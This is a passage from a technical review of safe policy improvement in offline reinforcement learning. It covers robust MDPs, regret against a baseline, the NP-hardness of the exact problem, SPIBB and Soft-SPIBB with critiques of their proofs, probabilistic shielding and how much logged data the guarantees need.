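| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Offer 1, corrected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Offer 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each offer half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each fixed choice ties with the baseline in one of the two models and beats it in the other. If customers reach the further stage with probability q, the corrected offer 1 improves on the baseline by q and offer 2 improves on it by 1 − q. A policy that gives each offer to half of the customers therefore improves on it by 0.5 whatever q is. With the robust MDP, the shop keeps the baseline instead, because the candidate is offer 2, whose worst case of 2 does not exceed the baseline's best case of 2.

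In this example, random policies can guarantee an improvement of 0.5 and fixed policies can guarantee none, so Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant bounds the ratio between the two guarantees. One of their referees reasonably asked why they measured the loss as a ratio rather than a difference, which is 0.5 here and can never exceed the range of possible returns. Even so, a solver that considers only fixed policies can report that no guaranteed improvement exists when one does.

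### Regret against the baseline and regret against the best policy

In this literature, "regret" usually means a policy's loss in each model measured against the best policy for that model, rather than against the baseline. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this definition and traces the approach to work by Xu and Mannor in 2009. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, notes that neither kind of regret is a special case of the other in this setting, because the baseline stays fixed while the best policy changes from model to model.

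Only minimising regret against the baseline gives safety. Suppose there are two possible models. The baseline returns 10 in model A and 0 in model B, another policy returns 0 in A and 10 in B, and a compromise returns 6 in both. The best achievable return is 10 in each model, so the compromise has a worst-case regret of 4 against the best policy. No mixture of the three does better, so an analyst who minimises this regret will choose the compromise. If A is the true model, the shop's return then falls from 10 to 6. The compromise also has a worst-case regret of 4 against the baseline, but the baseline has a regret of 0 against itself, so the direct method keeps the baseline.

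### How much the solution can lose

The paper also bounds the solution's loss against the truly best policy, π*:

loss ≤ the smaller of [2γRmax/(1−γ)²] · (ē* + ē_B) and the baseline's own loss

Here ē* is the best policy's average error in the true model, as in RaMDP's bound, and ē_B is the baseline's.

The derivation starts from advantages over the baseline. The loss equals the true advantage of π* minus the true advantage of the solution. The solution's true advantage is at least its worst-case advantage. That in turn is at least the worst-case advantage of π*, because the solution has the highest worst-case advantage of all policies and π* is one of them. (A referee questioned this step, on the grounds that π* is the best policy only in the true model. It doesn't matter, since the step uses only the fact that π* is a policy.) So

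loss ≤ true advantage of π* − worst-case advantage of π*

The remaining step splits each advantage into two returns and bounds the change in each separately. Between the true model and any other model in the set, the return of π* changes by at most [2γRmax/(1−γ)²] · ē*, and the baseline's return by at most the same expression with ē_B in place of ē*. The factor of 2 appears because the two models may lie on opposite sides of the estimate. All the values here are ordinary returns, so the proof does not have the gap that affects RaMDP's bound.

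The final split loses the benefit of optimising the improvement directly. In the example of the confirmation messages, the true and worst-case advantages of the new policy are both 1, so the inequality before the split correctly gives a loss of zero. After the split, the new policy's fall from 11 to −9 counts in full, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 1, the baseline's own loss. The shop also loses 1 with the robust MDP. The published bounds for the two methods are identical, although the methods behave very differently.

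The bound is still tight. This example has the same form as the paper's, with numbers added. Let γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, and let two offers each lead either to a state worth 10 or to one worth −10. The error is 0.1 for each offer.

| Chance of the good state | Baseline's offer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | 45% | 55% |
| True model | 40% | 60% |
| Worst model for the alternative | 50% | 50% |

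The alternative guarantees no improvement, so the baseline is a solution, and keeping it loses 0.9 · 20 · 0.2 = 3.6. The starting state has an occupancy of 0.1, so ē* and ē_B are both 0.01, and the bound is also 180 · 0.02 = 3.6.

In this case, poor data on the baseline accounts for half of the loss. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* reports the same dependence in later work that replaces the return with the improvement over a reference policy. The guarantees are similar, but the log must also cover the reference policy. A log produced by the baseline normally does.

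### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the worst model for one policy is easy when the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the policy's state values determine which way to shift probability in each state. Comparing two policies involves two sets of values. A shift that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's even more, and an early shift changes how much later shifts matter to each policy. Petrik and colleagues state that both finding the best policy and computing the guaranteed improvement of a given policy are NP-hard.

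Their proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Their example is

(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b)

where setting b to true is enough. The proof's signs are inconsistent, and it has a deeper problem as well. A cleaner construction comes from Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and the version below follows it.

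For each place where a variable occurs in the formula, the MDP has two uncertain states, which work like switches. If the "true" switch is on and the "false" switch is off, the variable counts as true at that place. Rectangularity means that nature, the imagined adversary, can set every switch separately, so a may be true in the first bracket and false in the second. The two policies take different routes through the same switches:

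- The new policy goes through the brackets in order, looking in each one for a place whose switches make it true. The route ends with a payoff of −1 if every bracket has such a place, and 0 otherwise.
- The baseline's route starts by drawing one variable at random. A further switch gives the variable's official value, and the route then visits the switch for that value at every place where the variable occurs. It ends with a payoff of +1 if all of them are on, and 0 otherwise.

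Each place needs two switches because the policies have no memory. Once the official value is "true", the baseline's route contains only "true" switches, so the current state alone determines which value is being checked.

Nature wants the new policy's return to be low and the baseline's to be high. Either is easy alone. To make every bracket true, nature can give a different value at each place, and to make every variable consistent, it can ignore the brackets. To reach a difference of −1 − 1 = −2, the same switches have to do both, and that is possible exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If it has none, there are two cases. Either some bracket fails, and the difference is at least −1, or at least one of the n variables is inconsistent, and the difference is at least −(2 − 1/n). Setting a switch to an intermediate probability gains nothing, because each route meets a switch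 at most once, which makes the difference linear in each probability. A fast method for computing the worst-case improvement would therefore solve satisfiability fast. (With discounting, the construction enlarges the payoffs to compensate and pads all routes to the same length.)

The proof by Petrik and colleagues uses the same two checks. It first sets the payoffs at −1 for the new policy and +1 for the baseline, then gives their returns as 1 and −1. The deeper problem is that the two policies take different actions in every state. When the uncertainty set is rectangular, nature can then choose the transitions of each policy separately, with no trade-off between them. Engelen and colleagues say the 2016 proof is valid only under a restrictive constraint on the policies, and they prove the result for comparing two policies without that constraint. In their construction, both policies take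 the same action at each switch and differ only afterwards.

This covers checking a given policy. The 2016 proof also rules out the possibility that the best policy is easy to check. It assigns a penalty of 3 to every baseline action, which is more than a policy could gain by using one. The same technique works with shared switches, as long as the penalties add up to the same total on every path the baseline can take.

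The difficulty depends on how the set of models is described. As a referee noted, if the shop had a list of all the models, it could try each one. But a rectangular set is a short description of a very long list. The small formula above has six places and four variables, which makes 16 switches and 65,536 combinations.

Even trying every combination is not always enough. Engelen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.5 and a single uncertain probability x. With probability 1 − x, a customer goes to a state worth 2. Otherwise the customer goes to a state where one policy sends them back to the start and the other gives up on them. Let the first policy be the baseline and the second the new one. The new policy then falls short by

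x(1 − x)/(4 − x)

which is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, but about 0.07 at x ≈ 0.54. An analyst who checked only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that the new policy is safe. This happens because the baseline can pass through the uncertain transition repeatedly.

Engelen and colleagues show that the comparison takes polynomial time when the two policies share no uncertain state-action pair, because nature can then minimise the new policy's return and maximise the baseline's independently. But in that case the guaranteed improvement is the same as the one the 2016 acceptance test computes. For a given policy, the direct comparison can therefore help only when the policy shares uncertain state-action pairs with the baseline, which is also when it can be hard to compute.

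### The case where the baseline's transitions are known

The direct problem becomes tractable if the error function is zero for the action that the baseline takes in each state. (The 2016 paper assumes that the baseline takes one fixed action per state.) The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. The problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, which the shop can solve in polynomial time.

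The acceptance test also becomes unnecessary. The baseline's worst-case return now equals its true return, so the policy with the highest worst-case return is at least as good as the baseline. The 2015 paper assumes only that the baseline's total return is known, which isn't enough. If a shop knows only the total, the baseline's computed worst case is still too low, and solving the robust MDP may produce a policy that is worse than the baseline.

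### The approximate algorithm

Petrik and colleagues turn this special case into a general method. Their approximate algorithm sets the error to zero for every action the baseline would take, leaves the other errors unchanged, and solves the resulting robust MDP. The new policy tends to keep the baseline's action where the alternatives have little data and to depart from it where they have plenty. In the confirmation message example, the algorithm finds the improvement because the uncertain renewal offer is part of the baseline, so its error is set to zero.

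The paper gives two reasons for ignoring the baseline's errors. One is that the baseline usually produced the log, so its transitions are well estimated. The other is that errors in shared transitions affect both policies alike, so they cancel out in the difference. Both reasons hold in some states but not in others. The log has plenty of data on the baseline's action only in states that customers reach under the baseline. Errors cancel only to the extent that the two policies lead customers to the uncertain state about equally often.

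A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how both reasons can fail together. Let γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1.

- At the start, the baseline earns 0.5 a week for ever, for a return of 5, and the shop knows this exactly.
- The shop could instead enrol customers in a free trial. Enrolment is automatic, so this transition has no error either.
- During the trial, the baseline's rule is to send a renewal notice. The log contains four such cases from an old experiment, and all four customers became subscribers worth 10.
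- In truth, half of the customers who get the notice subscribe, and the other half end up in disputes worth −10. The error for the notice is 1, which covers this possibility.

Sending the notice is the baseline's action, so the algorithm sets that action's error to zero. It calculates the trial's value as 0.9 · 0.9 · 10 = 8.1 and adopts the trial, which reduces the shop's true return from 5 to 0. Solving the exact problem would have kept the baseline, as would using the robust MDP or RaMDP with an acceptance test.

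The approximate algorithm therefore has no safety guarantee, even if the original error function is correct everywhere. The bound on the loss no longer holds either. A referee for Petrik and colleagues asked whether the algorithm could be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution, and the example suggests that it can. The algorithm would also have chosen the trial over a baseline worth 8, for a loss of 8, and larger rewards would increase the loss in proportion. The evidence for the algorithm consists of simulations.

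Another referee asked how the approximate algorithm was better than solving the robust MDP without the acceptance test, which has no guarantee either. The two methods fail in different cases. In the free trial example, the untested robust MDP would have stayed with the baseline. But suppose the baseline's current offer is worth 8 and has little data, while an alternative with plenty of data is worth 5. The untested robust MDP switches if the worst-case value of the current offer is below 5, and the shop loses 3. The approximate algorithm treats the estimated value of the current offer as its true value, so it keeps the offer if the estimate is above 5. This bias towards the baseline's actions is usually better for a shop that mainly wants to avoid a decline.

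The shop can restore safety by applying an acceptance test with the original errors to the algorithm's policy. The hardness result also applies to a test that judges both policies in the same model, so in practice the shop would have to use the separate comparison. The improvement in the confirmation-message example fails that test, because −9 would have to exceed 10. Laroche and colleagues, whose candidates never passed such a test, raise this objection in the 2019 version of their paper.

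Laroche and colleagues also object that the central assumption is very restrictive. The algorithm sets the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. If the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, all errors are zero and the robust MDP becomes the estimated model, so the shop is back to trusting its log completely. All the baselines in their experiments were of this kind. They left the method out of their comparison for these reasons, and because it needs so much computation that its safety is hard to test except on simple tasks.

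The 2016 paper defined its algorithm only for baselines with one fixed action per state, so this objection concerns an extension of it. The restriction matters in practice because a baseline that never varies its actions leaves no data about the alternatives, and the shop has to get that data elsewhere. A less drastic extension could treat the average of the transitions over the actions a random baseline mixes as known, since the baseline's return depends only on that average, and leave each action's own error in place. A surprisingly good result for one offer would then imply a worse one for the others in the same state. This ties together the errors of different actions, which the rectangular sets in the 2016 paper do not allow.

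## Guarantees from restricting the policy instead of penalising reward

A shop can also leave its rewards and estimated model unchanged and limit how far the new policy may depart from the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's methods into those that lower the value of uncertain actions, including RaMDP, and those that use uncertainty to restrict which policies the algorithm may choose from. The central example of the second group is SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), by Laroche and colleagues, which copies the baseline wherever there are few records.

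RaMDP penalises a policy for every uncertain action on its path, even where the baseline takes the same action and faces the same uncertainty. SPIBB copies the baseline on uncertain actions instead of penalising them, so it avoids this source of conservatism.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

The shop first chooses a threshold, N∧. An action is rare in a given state if the log has fewer than N∧ records of it there, and common otherwise. The new policy must give every rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. It may divide the remaining probability among the common actions as it likes. Within these limits, SPIBB looks for the policy with the highest return in the estimated model:

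1. Start from the baseline.
2. Compute the estimated value of each action in each state, assuming that the shop follows the current policy afterwards.
3. In each state, leave the rare actions at their baseline probabilities and move all the other probability to the common action with the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 3 with one state and four actions. (The last column belongs to a looser variant, explained further on.)

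| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | rare | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| a₂ | 2 | common | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| a₃ | 3 | common | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| a₄ | 4 | rare | 20% | 20% | 20% |

SPIBB moves the 40% from a₂ to a₃, which raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. The naive policy would always choose a₄, which has the highest estimate, 4. But a₄ has few records, so its high estimate may be luck, as with the best-looking of the eleven offers. SPIBB therefore keeps the probability of a₄ at 20%, however high its estimate is.

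The threshold N∧ sets how cautious SPIBB is. At N∧ = 0 no action is rare, so SPIBB returns the naive policy. If N∧ is higher than every count in the log, SPIBB returns the baseline.

SPIBB can find improvements that the acceptance test of Petrik and colleagues rejects. For example, the shop that chooses between a plain confirmation message and one with an advertisement may have sent both to many customers, who then reach the renewal stage in hundreds of different states, each with only a few records. SPIBB copies the baseline's renewal offers, so the uncertainty about them doesn't stop it from sending everyone the advertisement.

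### The theorem and its slack

Laroche and colleagues start from a problem close to robust baseline regret: maximise the return in the estimated model, on the condition that in every model in the uncertainty set the new policy falls at most ζ short of the baseline. SPIBB doesn't solve this problem exactly. It searches a smaller set of policies for which a bound on ζ is available. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

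ρ(π,P) ≥ ρ(π_B,P) − ζ

where

ζ = [4Vmax/(1−γ)] · e∧ − [ρ(π,P̂) − ρ(π_B,P̂)]

Here Vmax bounds the size of any expected return and is at most Rmax/(1−γ), and e∧ is the error bound for an action with exactly N∧ records, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N∧. The second bracket is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model, which can't be negative because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB can select.

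When ζ is positive, the theorem allows the new policy to be worse than the baseline, so it doesn't guarantee strict safety. It does guarantee it if the estimated gain is at least as large as the first term of ζ. SPIBB has no acceptance test, but a shop could add one, since it can compute ζ from the log, the baseline and its chosen δ. The estimated gain depends on the policy, which depends on the threshold N∧, so the shop can use a binary search to find the N∧ that gives a desired slack, as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) notes.

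With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the first term is 400 · e∧. Its multiplier is more than double that of the earlier bound on the naive policy's loss, which was 180 · e_max. The new bound is still an improvement because the shop sets e∧ through its choice of N∧, whereas a single untried offer raises e_max to 2. Laroche and colleagues report that e_max would have been 2 in all their experiments. An untried offer doesn't affect the new bound, because SPIBB never makes it more often than the baseline does.

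Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off, because with a higher one more actions count as rare and there is less room to improve the policy. In the gridworld experiments of Laroche and colleagues, no return can exceed 1, yet with a threshold of 20 the theorem's slack exceeds 100 for any δ. Good results at such settings are evidence that the copying rule works, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

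### How rare actions drop out of the proof

The bound leaves out errors in rare actions, even though the new policy still takes them. The proof handles these actions by grouping each common action with the rare ones that follow it.

After a common action, the policy may take a run of rare actions before it takes the next common one. During that run, every policy that SPIBB can choose behaves exactly like the baseline. The runs end at the same rate under all these policies, because the total probability of common actions in each state is fixed. The proof therefore treats a common action and the run after it as one long action, called an option. The policies differ only in which options they choose, and each option has at least N∧ records, because the log includes the run that followed each common action.

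The rest of the proof applies the argument behind G, the earlier bound on how far estimated and true returns can differ, to options. For any policy that SPIBB may choose, the two returns differ by at most 2Vmax · e∧/(1−γ). The theorem adds this bound once for the new policy and once for the baseline, which gives the factor of 4, and then subtracts the estimated gain. Laroche and colleagues suspect that half this bound would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

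One step of the proof has a gap. The error bound applies to the frequencies of complete runs in the log, but the proof uses it for the estimated model with which SPIBB plans. That model combines single transitions from different visits, so it can give a run a somewhat different probability from its frequency in the log. The proof does not limit this difference.

The argument also requires that the baseline produced the log, a condition the paper states in a footnote. Without it, SPIBB can fail in the free-trial example, where four lucky renewal notices made a worthless trial look better than the current policy. Suppose the log also has a thousand enrolments from a period when the shop sent no notices. Enrolling is then common in the log, but sending the notice is rare. SPIBB therefore copies the baseline's choice to send the notice, estimates its value from the same four cases, and adopts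 the trial. If the baseline had produced the log, a notice would have followed each of the thousand enrolments, and about half of those customers would have ended up in disputes.

The condition may matter less in practice. Laroche and colleagues repeated their gridworld experiment with logs from a policy that acted at random. SPIBB failed to be completely safe only when both the threshold was 10 or less and the log had at most 20 trajectories (complete runs from start to goal).

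If a firm's baseline is a fixed rule that always takes the same action in a given state, its log has no records of the alternatives, so they all count as rare and SPIBB leaves the policy unchanged. SPIBB can only help if the baseline varies its actions, so Scholl and colleagues made their hand-written baseline act at random 10% of the time.

The shop doesn't need a written version of its current rule, because SPIBB can use an estimate of that rule made from the log. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove guarantees relative to the true baseline when SPIBB copies such an estimate.

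### Lowering rare actions without raising them

In the four-action example, SPIBB keeps choosing a₁ 10% of the time, although a₁ has the lowest estimate. Laroche and colleagues also propose a variant that may reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimate to the lowest, giving each rare action its baseline probability until it reaches a common action, which gets the rest. In the example, a₄ gets its 20% and a₃ the remaining 80%, for an average estimated value of 3.2.

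The variant still converges to the best policy within its constraints, but the improvement theorem no longer holds for it. It drops a rare action because the action's estimated value is low, and a low estimate may be as wrong as a high one. Suppose that a₁ has a true value of 10 and that the other three estimates are correct. On average, the baseline then earns 3.5, SPIBB earns 3.9 and the variant earns 3.2. The proof fails because the variant no longer behaves like the baseline during sequences of rare actions.

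In most of the paper's experiments, however, the variant was safer and performed better than the version with the proof. A reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are more often bad than good, and dropping them usually helps. The experiment with random logs supports this explanation, because an action's rarity in those logs is unrelated to its quality, and the version with the proof did slightly better.

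### Soft-SPIBB and the assumption behind it

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N∧ = 100, an offer with 99 records must keep its old probability, while an offer with 100 records can take over completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change for which, in every state x,

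Σₐ e(x,a) · |π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)| ≤ ε

Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget if the action has a larger error. Suppose that free delivery has an error of 0.1 and an offer tried five times has an error of 1. With a budget of 0.11, the shop can move 10% of its browsing customers from free delivery to that offer, because 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.11. It could instead move 55% of them to an offer with an error of 0.1. SPIBB is the special case in which rare actions have an infinite error and all the others have an error of ε/2.

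A fast approximate version of the algorithm moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action that offers the largest gain per unit of error. It continues until it has used up the budget or only the best action is left to take from. In Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, this version improved on SPIBB in both average return and safety.

Soft-SPIBB has two proofs of safety. One requires the new policy to be advantageous, meaning that in every state its actions are on average at least as good as the baseline's, assuming the agent follows the baseline afterwards. Soft-SPIBB is guaranteed to meet this condition only if it stops after one round of improvement. In later rounds, it evaluates actions assuming the agent follows the new policy afterwards, so the condition can fail.

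The other proof covers the full algorithm but needs an assumption about how errors grow along a path. There has to be a number κ below 1/γ such that, for every state x and action a,

Σ P(x′|x,a) · π_B(a′|x′) · e(x′,a′) ≤ κ · e(x,a)

where the sum runs over all next states and actions. The left side is the error that the shop expects to meet one step later if it follows the baseline. The error in an action's estimated value combines its own error, the next step's error discounted by γ, the error after that discounted by γ², and so on. If errors grow by at most a factor κ per step, these terms shrink like powers of κγ, and their sum is finite as long as κγ is below 1.

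Scholl and colleagues found a simple MDP that violates the assumption. Its starting state has a single action, which leads with equal probability to one of n end states. Suppose n is 4 and the log has 100 records of the starting state, split evenly into 25 for each end state. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of records, so it doubles from 1/10 of a constant at the starting state to 1/5 of it at each end state. In general, an even split multiplies the error by √n. An uneven split raises the average error further, because the error increases more in the states with few records than it decreases in the others.

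The assumption therefore fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ. Two end states are enough for any discount factor above about 0.707, while five are needed for γ = 0.5. The failure comes from an ordinary property of logs. When paths branch, the records divide among the branches, so each branch has fewer records than the state before it. Errors can stay level only if paths also merge again.

The example undermines the proof of safety, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. With only one action there is only one policy, so the new policy can't be worse than the baseline. The assumption also fails in less contrived cases. Scholl and colleagues tested it on the randomly generated MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied it for every state and action. By then Simão and colleagues, among others,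 had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe.

### The repaired algorithm

Scholl and colleagues built their repair on the proof for advantageous policies because that proof doesn't need the assumption about growth. They first had to correct it, because it applied Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model. The inequality limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expectation, and those values aren't such averages. The repair replaces them with the average return that followed each action in the log. SPIBB's proof has a similar gap where it moves from the log to the estimated model.

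The resulting algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, is Soft-SPIBB's fast version with an additional check. In every state, the new policy's actions must have an average logged return at least as high as the baseline's. With probability at least 1−δ, its true value in every state is then at least the baseline's value minus

ε · Gmax/(1−γ)

where Gmax bounds the return of any single run. The proof splits each action's true value under the baseline into its logged average and an error. The check ensures that the part based on averages can't favour the baseline. The budget limits the error part to ε · Gmax for each visit to a state, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ).

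This guarantee holds separately in every state, so the new policy can't make large gains from browsing customers at the expense of lapsed ones. It also requires the logged returns for each action to be independent, which many logs don't satisfy. When one customer passes through the same state twice, both returns include all the profits from the second visit onward.

The settings that work best in practice give no useful guarantee here either. On the river task, with γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 80, a budget of 0.01 gives a slack of 8. The best-performing budget was 1, which gives a slack of 800. It was used with δ = 1, so the guarantee holds only with probability at least zero. With each algorithm at its best settings, the repaired one did slightly worse than the original. The best SPIBB-type method on both benchmarks was another heuristic without a proof, which counts only increases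 in an action's probability against the budget.

### When the baseline itself does harm

All these methods use the baseline as the standard, and SPIBB also copies parts of it. If a hospital's current protocol harms one patient in a hundred through a treatment with few records, SPIBB's policy keeps prescribing that treatment at the same rate. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB only assumes the baseline is safe, without limiting the chance of harm. They add a shield, which removes actions whose risk is too high.

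The hospital has to supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states such as recovery, and a map of which transitions are possible at all. The method then works as follows:

1. From the log, compute an interval for each possible transition probability, so that all the intervals together contain the true values with probability at least 1−δ.
2. For each action in each state, find the lowest probability, over all models within the intervals, of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one. This calculation assumes that the hospital takes the safest available actions afterwards.
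3. Remove the action if its worst-case chance of failure is above a limit θ.
4. Remove the same actions from the baseline, and divide their probability equally among the actions that remain.
5. Run SPIBB with the shielded baseline in place of the original.

With probability at least 1−δ, every action that passes the shield has a true risk of at most θ, provided that the hospital acts as safely as possible from then on, which the policy that SPIBB returns may not do. Suppose a protocol has five stages, each offering a harmless treatment and one that harms 15% of patients. With θ at 20%, the shield allows the harmful treatment at every stage, because the remaining stages could all use the harmless one. A policy that always prescribes the harmful treatment harms 56% of patients. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. To limit a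 policy's total risk, the hospital would need a constraint on the whole path.

With the shield, SPIBB's "no worse than the baseline" guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original, for example if the shield removes a profitable action with a small risk. The original baseline also produced the log, so the condition in SPIBB's proof no longer holds exactly.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment and δ = 0.1 for the intervals:

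| Benchmark | Task | States | Actions | N∧ | Risk limit θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal, avoid five traps | 50 | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat near a waterfall without going over | 26 | 5 | 7 | 20% |
| Frozen Lake | Cross an 8 × 8 grid with holes | 64 | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| Pacman | Cross a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts | 117,649 | 4 | 3 | 1% |

They added the shield to SPIBB and to DUIPI, which subtracts a penalty based on the estimated variance of each action's value. With small logs, the shielded versions generally had higher average returns, and the gain was larger in the 1%-CVaR, the average over the worst 1% of runs (here ten runs). In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. In the other environments, some worst-case results fell below the range of the main plots, which stopped at −60 for Wet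 Chicken, −5 for Frozen Lake and −4 for Random MDPs. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well.

In Frozen Lake, the shielded policies almost never had a negative return. With little data, they did this by avoiding the holes without ever reaching the goal. In Random MDPs, even the shielded policies started with returns slightly below zero, because many actions there risk eventually ending in a trap.

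Part of the gain comes from information that the unshielded methods don't have. Random MDPs have about 800 possible transitions, and by the paper's formula an action needs five records before its intervals are informative. With fewer, the worst case is that every transition that could lead to a trap does, so the shield depends almost entirely on the map and the list of traps. Some states then have no action within the limit. There, the algorithm allows the action closest to the limit and any others of similar risk, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

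The baselines were also easy to make safer, since in three of the four tasks they chose actions at random half the time. The experiments measure harm only through the return, because every unsafe state carries a negative reward. A positive average return can still include visits to unsafe states if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. The experiments don't test the case where a hospital would most need a shield, which is when the reward function doesn't count the harm.

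## How much data the guarantees need

RaMDP, the robust MDP and SPIBB all depend on an error function, and the examples so far have assumed its values. In practice, a shop has to compute them from the number of records in its log. The standard formula gives such large errors that, in a task with only 25 states, RaMDP can need more than a hundred million records of every state-action pair before it accepts a clear improvement. Much of this data guards against errors that can't happen or wouldn't matter, and later papers describe several ways to reduce the amount needed.

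### From counts to an error function

Suppose the log has N records of action a in state x. Petrik and colleagues use Weissman's inequality to bound the error for one state-action pair, then extend the bound to all pairs.

Weissman's inequality rests on a property of the L1 distance. It equals twice the largest amount by which the frequencies overstate the true probability of any group of next states, such as "browsing or lapsed". For one fixed group, each record is a yes-or-no outcome. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the frequency exceeds the true probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−Nε²/2). There are 2^|X| groups, and two of them (the empty group and the group of all states) can't be wrong. Adding up the chances for the others gives

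Pr( ‖P(·|x,a) − P̂(·|x,a)‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|X| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

Adding chances in this way is a union bound, and it is valid however the errors are related. A second union bound covers all |X||A| state-action pairs. If each pair may fail with probability δ/(|X||A|), solving for ε gives the error function:

e(x,a) = √[ (2/N) · log( |X||A| 2^|X| / δ ) ]

The logarithm is natural. With probability at least 1−δ, the uncertainty set then contains the true model.

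Halving the error takes four times as many records. Raising the confidence takes relatively few more, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. With 25 states and 4 actions, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 19% more records. The number of states matters much more, because the term 2^|X| makes the logarithm grow in proportion to |X|. The number of records needed per state-action pair therefore grows roughly in line with the number of states, and so does the number of pairs. Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the whole dataset has to grow with about the square of the number of states.

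The formula makes several assumptions that a real log may not meet:

- **The states form a finite list.** If a state includes a continuous quantity, such as a customer's exact spending, the log may never contain the same state twice.
- **The records of a pair are independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't change.** As noted earlier, δ doesn't cover missing information in the states or changes in customers' behaviour.
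- **The log covers every pair.** An untried pair has the maximum error of 2. In the 25-state task, so does any pair with 12 records or fewer, because the formula then gives more than 2.

Petrik and colleagues also treat N as fixed in advance, but in a business's log, N depends on where customers went. Another union bound over all possible values of N corrects for this. For a log of a million records, it raises the errors in the 25-state task by about 25%.

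In the earlier example of a regular customer and two offers, RaMDP accepted the new offer once its error was below 0.033, and the robust MDP once it was below 0.044. With two states, two offers and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a requirement of about 10,400 records of the new offer for RaMDP and 5,800 for the robust MDP.

### The bill for a 25-state grid

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states and 4 actions. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.95. For δ = 0.1, the logarithm in the error function is 24.2, so

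e(x,a) = 6.96/√N

RaMDP multiplies this by γRmax/(1−γ), which is 19, to get a penalty of about 132/√N per step. With 10,000 records of every pair, the penalty is 1.3 per step, although the agent can earn a total reward of at most 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 per step would take about 17.5 billion records of each pair.

A shop doesn't need a penalty that small to accept a change, so it is fairer to compare the penalty with the size of the improvement. Suppose a new policy reaches the goal in ten steps, for a return of 0.63, and the baseline's known return is 0.53. The discounted weights of the ten steps add up to about 8, so RaMDP accepts the policy once eight times the penalty is below 0.1, the difference between the two returns. That takes 113 million records of each pair.

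Most of this data is needed because the analysis assumes nothing about the grid. The table shows how the amount changes when two facts about the grid are added.

| What is known | Penalty per step | Records per pair for a penalty of 0.001 | Records per pair to accept the ten-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards lie between −1 and 1 | 132/√N | 17.5 billion | 113 million |
| Every return also lies between 0 and 1 | 3.3/√N | 10.9 million | 70,000 |
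| Each action also has at most four known next states | 2.1/√N | 4.4 million | 28,000 |

The general formula allows for state values as high as 20. In the grid, the agent collects the reward only once, so all values lie between 0 and 1. By the midpoint argument used earlier for the robust MDP, half of that range, 0.5, can replace 20 in the penalty. This reduces the penalty by a factor of 40 and the number of records needed by a factor of 1,600.

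Knowing the possible next states replaces 2^25 with 2^4 in the logarithm, but this knowledge has to come from outside the log. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell treated every transition missing from the data as impossible. This makes the sets smaller but weakens the guarantee, since a transition with probability one in a thousand will be missing from about 90% of logs with a hundred records.

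Even the last row requires 2.8 million records in total, spread evenly over the 100 pairs. In tests by Scholl and colleagues on a similar task, the penalty that performed best was about forty times smaller than the formula's.

The amount of data required also depends heavily on the discount factor γ. In a task that never ends, a policy's total penalty is proportional to γ/(1−γ)², and the number of records needed is proportional to the square of that expression. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the required data by about 680.

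### Knowledge that removes unknowns

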